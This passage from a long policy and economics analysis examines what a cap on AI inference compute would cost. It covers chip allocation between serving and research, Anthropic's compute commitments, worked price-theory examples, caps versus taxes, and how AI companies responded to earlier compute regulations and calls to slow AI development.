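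Racks have no spare capacity at peak demand. Above about 870 users per rack, calculation becomes the bottleneck, so doubling the number of users doubles everyone's wait without producing any more output. The company then has to accept slow replies, limit use or find more chips. The threshold falls to about 130 users when requests have 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents.

Some chips are also better suited to serving models than to training them. Nadella said Microsoft had optimised the networking and memory of Maia 200, its own AI chip, for running models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A company could easily use chips like these for research agents or data generation, but they would probably be poorly suited to training a large model.

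Networking also limits which work the racks that serve customers can take on. A large training run splits one job across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it needs fast connections between racks. Racks scattered across many sites can't easily take on such a run. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes and Epoch's rack has 13,400 gigabytes of memory, so each rack can serve customers on its own, and could run research agents too.

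Moving chips from training to customers is easier, because serving them doesn't need the extra connections. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre in May 2026, and its agreements with Anthropic covered capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026).

Contracts can limit a company's ability to reassign chips more than technology does. Hood said that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers run for the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft, which spreads the cost of such equipment over six years, can't simply take those chips back for its own research. SpaceX is much less constrained by its deal with Anthropic. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take back chips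 that serve Claude's users and use them for Grok about three months after giving notice.

Ordinary subscribers have the weakest claim to compute, since a company can change their limits almost overnight, but their ability to leave protects them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying for its chips even if its customers go elsewhere.

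Cloud partners control another part of the compute, including what Amazon uses to run Claude and what Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move this capacity to research. Since April 2026, OpenAI has not even received a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models. Although OpenAI may be unable to move these chips to research, Microsoft might be able to move them to its own, so the chips won't necessarily keep serving customers.

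### Daily competition or fixed budgets

People who follow the industry disagree about how directly customers and researchers compete for chips. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, said in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that the two compete constantly inside AI companies. He said the competition intensifies as AI becomes a bigger business, because compute used for research is not available for customers. He wondered whether companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT.

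An unnamed commenter replied that the trade-off is far less flexible. According to the commenter, each research team at a top laboratory gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips almost fully in use, and an afternoon of heavy ChatGPT use would not change that budget.

The episodes give each side some support. Anthropic's reported training schedule is close to what Heim imagined, and OpenAI did take chips from research at short notice. But Altman described the measures as "unnatural", which suggests that taking chips from research was not routine. Hood likewise called the placement of new GPUs a long-term decision. Companies probably set computing budgets for research months ahead, then adjust them slightly through daily scheduling and occasionally borrow research chips in an emergency. If researchers do keep their chips fully busy, borrowing them even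 briefly delays some experiments.

The disagreement matters most for a cap that arrives with little warning. Companies would then cut whatever they could cut fastest, and subscribers' allowances are an obvious candidate. If a cap lasted for years, managers could account for it when they set the next research budget, so even budgets fixed in advance could change.

### Why a cap would differ from a shortage

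Companies expect shortages to pass. Microsoft said in July 2026 that it was on course to roughly double its capacity in two years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on further growth. A research team can lend chips more readily if it expects to get them back, and subscribers may tolerate tight limits for two months. Under a broad inference cap, though, another 220,000 GPUs would not have let Anthropic provide more inference to anyone.

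The shortages may become chronic, though. Epoch's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Epoch expects prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. If that happens, the next few years could show the effects of a lasting cap better than the shortages so far have.

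Companies also partly choose how short of compute they are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and Axios reports that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than overbuy. Under a cap, a company that later decided it had been too cautious could not exceed the cap to correct this.

Competition also gives a company a reason to protect its customers in a shortage, because they can switch to a rival. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, which gave frustrated customers an alternative. If a cap held back every company at once, customers would have fewer alternatives, and each company could ration their use more harshly.

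A chip shortage differs from an inference cap mainly because it doesn't forbid any particular use. OpenAI could use any chips it freed by closing Sora for coding customers, training or research agents. A broad inference cap would leave training unlimited, so a shortage is closer to a cap on all compute.

A research cap would create the opposite problem, since a company could have plenty of chips that it was not allowed to use for research. Companies' behavior during a shortage can't show what they would do with those chips, but Meta's recent experience may give some indication. In July 2026, Meta's AI agents were developing more slowly than it had hoped, and it was reportedly considering selling some of its computing capacity to outside customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026).

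## Economic estimates of what a broad cap would cost

There is no standard estimate of what an inference cap would cost. Economists have studied how much people value AI, how much time it saves workers and how much it may add to growth, but this work doesn't estimate the cost of limiting it. For now, any estimate has to be indirect, built from those studies, simple price theory and AI companies' accounts. Such an estimate is better at showing what the cost depends on than at giving a total.

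### Five costs that overlap

A broad cap could cause at least five kinds of loss. AI companies could lose revenue. Users could lose consumer surplus, the value they get from AI beyond what they pay for it. Firms that rely on AI could produce less. Owners of chips and data centres could be left with stranded investment, or equipment they can't use as planned. The economy could also grow less in later years.

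These estimates overlap, so adding them up would overstate the loss. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100 to review contracts, which saves $300 of its lawyers' time, and the AI company spends $40 on compute for the job. If a cap prevents the sale, the law firm loses $300 of output, or $200 after subtracting the fee it no longer pays, and the AI company loses $100 of revenue. Those three figures add up to $600, but the economy loses only $260, which is the $300 of lawyers' time minus the $40 of resources that can now be used for something else. If the chips sit idle instead, the loss is closer to $300.

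Stranded investment is often double-counted in the same way. A data centre is worth roughly what its owner expects to earn from it, so a fall in its value mostly reflects lost future revenue, which the estimate may already include. Adding forgone growth can also count losses twice, because it consists of the other losses in later years.

### A 30% cut, worked through

Suppose customers buy 100 units of inference at $1 each, and each unit also costs $1 to supply. Demand is unit-elastic, which means customers' total spending stays the same when the price changes. If a cap then cuts inference by 30%, companies raise the price until customers want only 70 units. Customers still spend $100, so the price rises 43%, to $1.43.

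Customers are worse off by about $36, or 36% of their original spending. This is the area beside the demand curve between the old price and the new one:

loss = 100 × ln(1/0.7) ≈ 36

Of this, $30 goes to the companies, which collect 43 cents more on each of the 70 units. The other $6 or so is lost outright, because customers gave up 30 units that together were worth that much more than they cost.

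The companies profit more in this example because their revenue stays at $100 while their costs fall by $30. A cap divided among existing companies would work rather like a cartel's production quota. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. Customers would lose about $37 billion a year on that amount of spending, and the companies would gain all but about $6 billion of it.

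The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%.

| Assumption, per $100 of original spending | Price rise | Customers lose | Passes to sellers | Lost outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1 | 43% | $36 | $30 | $6 |
| Elasticity of 2 (many substitutes) | 20% | $16 | $14 | $3 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 (few substitutes) | 104% | $86 | $73 | $13 |
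| Elasticity of 1, demand doubles, cap stays at 70 units | 186% | $210 | $130 | $80 |

When customers have few substitutes, the price has to rise much further before enough of them cut back, and the uses they give up are worth more. The last row, in which demand has doubled, matters most for AI. Customers would buy 200 units without the cap, so a cap of 70 cuts their use by 65%. The outright loss is about 14 times as large as before, although the legal limit hasn't changed.

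Companies may also ration by quota instead of price, as they mostly did when compute ran short. Suppose a query costs $1 to serve, a hospital values it at $5 and a student values it at $1.10, and only one of them can have it. A higher price would put off the student, for a net loss of 10 cents. A lottery, or an equal limit for everyone, is as likely to turn away the hospital as the student. Turning away the hospital loses $4, so the average loss is $2.05. Quotas do benefit the customers who still get service, because they pay the old price and keep the money that would otherwise go to sellers.

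The $6 figure is probably too low for AI, because AI companies charge much more than it costs to serve a customer. If a unit sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to supply, each lost unit would also have contributed 50 cents to research and other fixed costs, so the outright loss rises to $21. If the supply cost is 18 cents, the highest estimate based on Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, the loss is $30 and the companies' gain shrinks to about $5.

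Falling compute per task softens the effects of a cap. If better software halves the compute each task needs, 70 units can do the work that 140 did before, and customers get more service than they had without a cap. But tasks also become cheaper, so with unit-elastic demand, customers would ask for twice as many, need as much compute as before and remain 30% short. The shortfall shrinks only if demand grows more slowly than efficiency. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is instead growing faster than the capacity to produce them.

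### What users and workers gain from AI

Many users pay nothing, so spending understates what they would lose. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. The average user wanted $98 to give it up. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gives about $97 billion for 2024, far more than AI companies earned from those users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

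These figures are for losing AI altogether. A 30% cut would cost users much less than 30% of the total if they could choose what to drop, since they would start with the uses they value least. The figures also come from a survey, where people may ask for more money to give up a familiar product than they would really accept.

Evidence on productivity is more mixed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with far larger gains for novices and little gain for the most experienced agents.

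*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time. The records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. This is compatible with the result for support agents, because those agents used a tool built for one repetitive job, while the Danish workers used general chatbots for tasks of their choosing.

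Both studies measured tools that are now old. Tests of newer ones by the evaluation group METR show how quickly such estimates go out of date. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers, who took 19% longer with AI. In a repeat of the experiment with later tools, reported in February 2026, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance is also some evidence of how much they would lose under a cap.

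*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates the productivity gain across the whole American workforce. Workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%, from which the paper estimates a 1.1% rise in productivity. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is worth about $330 billion a year. If a 30% cut in inference removed 30% of the gain, the loss would be about $100 billion a year.

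The $100 billion figure is very rough because it relies on workers' own reports and assumes that value is spread evenly over compute. A short chatbot answer uses far less compute than a coding agent, so firms could probably continue many of the uses in these surveys under a fairly tight cap. But people use AI much more now than when Bick and colleagues ran their survey. The figure also overlaps with the loss to customers in the worked example, because firms are customers too.

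Forgone growth could be much larger than any of this, or quite small. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the likely savings on each, and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) extrapolated from 100,000 conversations that AI would raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year for a decade, or almost 20% in total. That figure is probably too high for the models it covered, because Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and didn't count the time people spend checking answers. Acemoglu's estimate relied on early experiments with much weaker models, and is probably too low for today's.

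Reducing each estimated gain by 30% gives a loss of 0.2% of output after ten years using Acemoglu's figure and about 6% using Anthropic's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but no other input to the calculation varies nearly as much. Anyone who believes AI will soon transform the economy, including many people who want to slow it down, should expect a lasting broad cap to be very expensive.

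### Anthropic's compute contracts

AI companies have already promised to pay for chips they will use years from now. Press reports in the autumn of 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, $637 billion and about $800 billion. These totals come from different versions of its share-sale prospectus and cover different contracts, but they are consistent with each other.

Reuters took the lowest figure, $518 billion, from a confidential draft, in a story that KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

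By the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, several of these deals had grown. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the agreements with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at up to $120.5 billion. Kahn counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, including deals with two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Adding the Broadcom leases to Kahn's figure gives about $636 billion, close to the total in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* That total consists of $431 billion in minimum payments and $206 billion that Anthropic will owe only if it takes the full amount or the supplier delivers. It excludes the AMD deal and some later Google capacity, which have no fixed price.

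Those open-ended deals probably explain why Mowshowitz and Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, both give a figure of about $800 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed value. Adding this to $637 billion gives $787 billion to $812 billion.

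| Total | Version of the prospectus | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft | Six partners, including the full possible amount for xAI |
| $637 billion | 26 October | Seven providers, fixed amounts and stated maximums |
| About $800 billion | 26 October | Probably the same seven, plus deals without a fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All signed purchase commitments and leases, without the open-ended deals |
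| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic itself gave the two latest totals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company saying "substantially all" of the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of the newer total is due before the end of 2030.

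Anthropic would never pay some of this money if demand collapsed. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions that suppliers still have to meet or on contracts that one side can end. But only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year is of this kind, so Anthropic could do little to shrink its bill quickly. If Anthropic buys less than the agreed minimum from Google or Amazon, it also has to pay them the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

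In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for far less in return, about $10.8 billion of future service, according to Kahn.

These totals are payments for chips that Anthropic could still use, so none of them is the cost of a cap. Suppose inference takes 56% of its compute, as in the earlier example of a company that gives customers a third of its chips. A 30% cut in inference would then free about 17% of its chips, which account for roughly $12 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Under a broad cap, Anthropic could move many of those chips into training, which would limit the waste but also speed up the research that the cap was supposed to slow.

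Anthropic could absorb such a loss for a while. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected. A cap fixed for years could keep sales below even that level.

The owners of data centres would have less room to adjust. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so switching off part of it saves little. Epoch also projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of the biggest builders would be spending more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings, so a cap could also hurt their lenders.

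### The fall in AI shares

AI-related shares fell sharply in November 2026, when no cap was in place. Share prices depend on many things, including interest rates and doubts about future profits, so nobody can estimate the cost of a cap from that fall.

A serious proposal for a cap could cause investors to lose money before it became law, and pension savers would bear some of those losses. But a lower share price mostly reflects a lower estimate of future profits, so it should be grouped with lost revenue rather than lost output. A cap might not lower every AI company's shares. In the worked example, companies that sell inference gain from higher prices, while chip makers lose orders.

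### Caps and taxes

A government that wanted less inference could also tax it. In the worked example, a tax of 43 cents a unit would cut use by 30%, as the cap does, and customers would pay the same $1.43. But the $30 that went to sellers under the cap would go to the government, which could use it to compensate people who lost out. Auctioning permits under a cap would raise the same amount.

The two policies differ when demand is not what was expected. If demand is 50% higher, customers under the tax buy 105 units, more than they did before the government acted. Under the cap, they still get 70, but the price rises to $2.14. The government can therefore set the added cost per unit with a tax or the quantity with a cap, but it can't be certain of both.

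Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake is worse. His regulator has to choose a policy before knowing what restraint will cost, while firms learn their own costs and respond. The advantage of a tax over a cap is then approximately

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

where σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of each further unit of restraint rises, and b is how steeply the benefit of each further unit falls. A tax is better when c is larger than b. If harm is much the same for every unit of inference, b is close to zero, and missing the target by a few units does little damage. If harm jumps once inference passes some threshold, b is very large, and a cap is better. Greater uncertainty doesn't favour either policy but makes the choice between them matter more.

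Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies similar reasoning to AI. He favours caps for harms that arrive suddenly, such as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment. Caps give direct control over a quantity and may be easier to enforce, because inspectors can check physical equipment. Taxes make the economic impact more predictable and let the most valuable uses continue. They also weaken as AI improves, because companies become willing to pay more. Calero counts this as both a safety valve and a drawback.

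His version depends mainly on the shape of the harm, whereas Weitzman's formula compares the shape of the harm with that of the cost. The cost of restraint rises steeply, so a moderately sharp rise in harm may not be enough to justify a cap. With unit-elastic demand, a 30% cut raises the price by 43%, a 50% cut by 100% and a 70% cut by 233%.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the case for a cap further. Suppose catastrophe follows once inference passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Each extra unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the risk, so the expected harm rises smoothly even though the actual harm would come all at once. A cap is clearly better only if regulators have a fair idea of where the threshold is, or if even a small chance of passing it is unacceptable.

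A tax or a tradable cap on *all* inference also has a problem. It leaves inference to whoever will pay most for it, and a company racing to build better AI may well pay more to run a research agent than an accountant will pay to run a chatbot. Calero mentions this exception in a footnote. He also points out that the harm from a unit of compute, unlike the harm from a ton of carbon, depends heavily on who uses it. To slow research, he would therefore cap and tax research compute rather than all inference. He would tax deployment separately only if AI was causing mass unemployment.

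### Whether a research cap would make AI cheaper

Supporters of a research cap can reply that most of these costs needn't arise, and that customers might even gain. In the earlier example, a company with a million H100-equivalents already used 400,000 to serve customers, and a research cap of 400,000 freed another 200,000 for that purpose. With 50% more inference for sale and unit-elastic demand, the price would fall by a third. Customers would gain about $41 for every $100 they had been spending, which is more than they would lose from the 30% cut.

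This gain may not last. With unit-elastic demand, customers spend the same $100 whether the company serves them with 400,000 chips or 600,000, so the extra chips bring in no extra revenue. The company might leave some of the extra chips idle to keep prices up, and it would have little reason to replace them when they wore out. Customers could then end up with roughly the service they had before. They would do better if demand were more elastic, because lower prices would then increase total spending and pay for more chips.

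Customers would also wait longer for better products. If the number of tokens a dollar buys kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in the analysis that Forethought cites, ordinary progress would deliver a 50% increase in about two months. If a research cap delayed that progress by more than two months, customers would lose more from the delay than they gained from the extra chips. The comparison is crude, since some of those savings came from better hardware and competition, which a research cap wouldn't affect. But it also leaves out tasks that no current model can do, and more chips for serving customers wouldn't help with those.

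Slower progress could eventually reduce the supply of chips too. Better models bring in revenue, which attracts investment in new data centres. Calero expects that a cap lasting perhaps five years would slow the growth in capabilities and so reduce demand for compute. Hardware would then improve more slowly, because chipmakers learn by producing in large volumes. He is not confident of this, since the industry is already short of compute, and demand could fall a good deal before chipmakers had trouble selling everything they make.

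## How companies have responded to proposed limits on compute

No company has yet been subject to an inference cap, so predictions of the opposition have to start from fights over other rules. Between January 2024 and May 2025, the federal government and California tried to control access to computing power for AI through three measures. The federal government proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and later issued a rule limiting how many AI chips most countries could buy. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required the operators of very large data centres to be able to cut off a customer. None of the three took full effect.

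In 2026 the argument shifted to whether to slow AI development itself. Several leading developers now say they favour some form of slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta mostly don't. But people on both sides usually talk about the pace of progress, and very few have taken a public position on limiting inference.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud computing providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

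The proposal set no limit on how much compute a customer could use. A foreign firm could have run any amount of inference once it had identified itself, because the duty to report AI work covered only training. The main exemption allowed a provider with an approved programme to detect and deter abuse to ask Commerce to excuse it from the identity checks.

Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies, including the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, objected that the checks would be costly, intrude on customers' privacy and drive foreign business to providers abroad, and that serious criminals would get around them anyway. Microsoft was friendlier to the principle and had suggested in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) that cloud providers should know which customers were using powerful AI. A company that already vets large business customers can probably take on this duty more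 easily than a small hosting firm.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty on his first day back, in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so that part of the proposal stalled but kept its legal basis.

### The AI diffusion rule

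The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, is the closest precedent for a cap because it set quantities. It let the United States and 18 allies buy advanced AI chips almost freely and blocked nearly all sales to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights for the most powerful models.

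Much of the rule consisted of exemptions. Buyers could each order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards their country's quota. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's quota. Cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a trusted status that let them build in quota countries without using up the quota. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

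These exemptions were worth most to the largest companies. A trusted company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole ordinary quota.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, called a draft of the rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. He warned that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. That figure seems too high, because the rule exempted the United States and its closest allies, where most of the big buyers are, from country quotas.

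Microsoft first said it could meet the rule's security standards. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the quotas. He argued that customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones. Google told the White House in March that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers.

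Anthropic supported the rule. In April 2025 comments, it asked the Commerce Department to lower the 1,700-chip limit on one exemption because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. It also wanted countries under quotas to be able to buy more chips if they had strong data centre security. Nvidia replied that American firms should compete instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three groups of countries but make it easier to join the top one.

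The companies that sell chips and cloud services opposed the quotas, while two companies that mainly buy them accepted quotas on other buyers. Anthropic gave security reasons for its support and may well have meant them. But fewer chips for foreign buyers could also have meant more for Anthropic, so its support is no better evidence of sincerity than Nvidia's opposition.

The US Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because the rule was withdrawn, it is not known whether those countries would have switched to Chinese chips.

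### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, dealt mainly with the safety duties of companies that develop the most expensive models. A lesser-known section covered operators of "computing clusters", defined as connected machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to meet the definition, or about half as many at the faster 8-bit precision.

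The duties under SB 1047 began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The operator then had to establish the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train *or operate* models. This made SB 1047 the only one of the three measures that clearly extended to inference.

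A covered model had to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 H100s for a year, which at their theoretical speed could perform more than 10²⁶ operations. Because the trigger depended on how much compute a customer used, a company that rented that many chips only to run chatbots could also have met it.

Most of the opposition to California's SB 1047 concerned developers' liability rather than the bill's rules for computing clusters. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could push companies out of California. Meta said it would discourage open-weight models, and Google also opposed it. Business groups objected to making data centre operators collect information about customers and guess their intentions. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and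 then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Wiener had already made concessions to smaller companies. The $100 million threshold kept most start-ups out of the bill, and developers who spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's covered model were exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to how dangerous it was. A similar objection applies to a broad inference cap, which limits a company's computing regardless of its purpose. California's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without any duties on operators of computing clusters.

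### Developers who say they want to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' open letter, doesn't bind the signers' employers. It had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July 2026, including Dario Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two days later it had 1,273 verified signers, including people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

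Fortune (2026) calls the open letter from frontier lab employees careful and slightly vague. Its signatories ask for the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI, so someone could sign it and still oppose every existing proposal for using them. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but its statement put the need for pacing at "some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

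Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all slowed down but would lose ground if it slowed down alone. Anthropic's decisions in February 2026 fit that description. On 24 February, it removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It also raised $30 billion that month.

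In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one of them, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

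Anthropic takes the same position on acting alone in its October 2026 prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that the company will act alone on evaluators, but thinks the other pacing measures won't work unless the whole industry takes part. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build better AI. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes a related warning to investors that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. A prospectus has to list risks to the business, so this warning is weaker evidence of opposition than a letter to a legislator would be.

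Companies can't easily coordinate on their own. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amodei asked Washington to arrange or permit safety talks between competitors, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Antitrust would be an even bigger problem for a voluntary inference cap, because rivals who agreed to sell less would be forming a cartel. Companies would probably want a government to order the cap or explicitly protect them from antitrust law.

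In September, Amodei was open to limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. By the end of November, according to Parekh, he preferred to block models that become too capable before their safeguards are ready, because this rewards companies for making models safer. He also favoured a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

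OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both now support limits on what models can do, but neither has asked for an inference cap.

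### Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected an industry-wide slowdown three days after Amodei's first essay. He wrote that each AI company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, since people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. In a post quoted by Barmann (2026) in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, he also wrote that "committing the significant majority of compute towards serving people" was one of the best ways to develop AI safely, and contrasted this with racing towards AI that improves itself.

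The sentence contains no percentage or date, and no statement that Meta's researchers will lose chips, although it is sometimes taken to mean that Meta would move compute from research to inference. It comes close to endorsing the *aim* of an external-inference floor, but the rest of the post rejects the idea that anyone needs to impose one. Later that month, Zuckerberg said that companies could pause development over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make AI safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

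Meta had commercial reasons to favor serving people. It had just launched its Muse agent, and in July it was reportedly planning to sell compute and access to AI models to outside customers. According to *扎克伯格承认：Meta AI智能体研发不及预期* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, Meta's shares rose almost 9% on the day of that report and fell almost 5% the next, as analysts asked whether it had chips to spare and whether selling access to them would hold back its own AI. An index of chip makers' shares fell by more than 5% on both days, amid fears that technology companies had built too much.

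Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been less consistent. In August 2026 he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. A few weeks later he told CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also said that the United States should move as fast as it can, but without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). His August remark left the decision to each company, so he was not endorsing a binding limit.

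On 30 November, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Leading models take about 100 times as much computing to train, so the rules could also reach developers of much weaker systems, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argued that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller ones and would gain an advantage.

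He was not talking about inference, but fixed costs would matter under a cap too. Suppose every company had to pay $5 million a year for audits of how it uses its chips. That would be 10% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $50 million a year, but less than 0.02% for Anthropic, based on its revenue in the first half of 2026. A higher threshold would largely answer the objection, as long as large companies couldn't split themselves up to stay below it.

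### What chip makers and cloud companies would probably do

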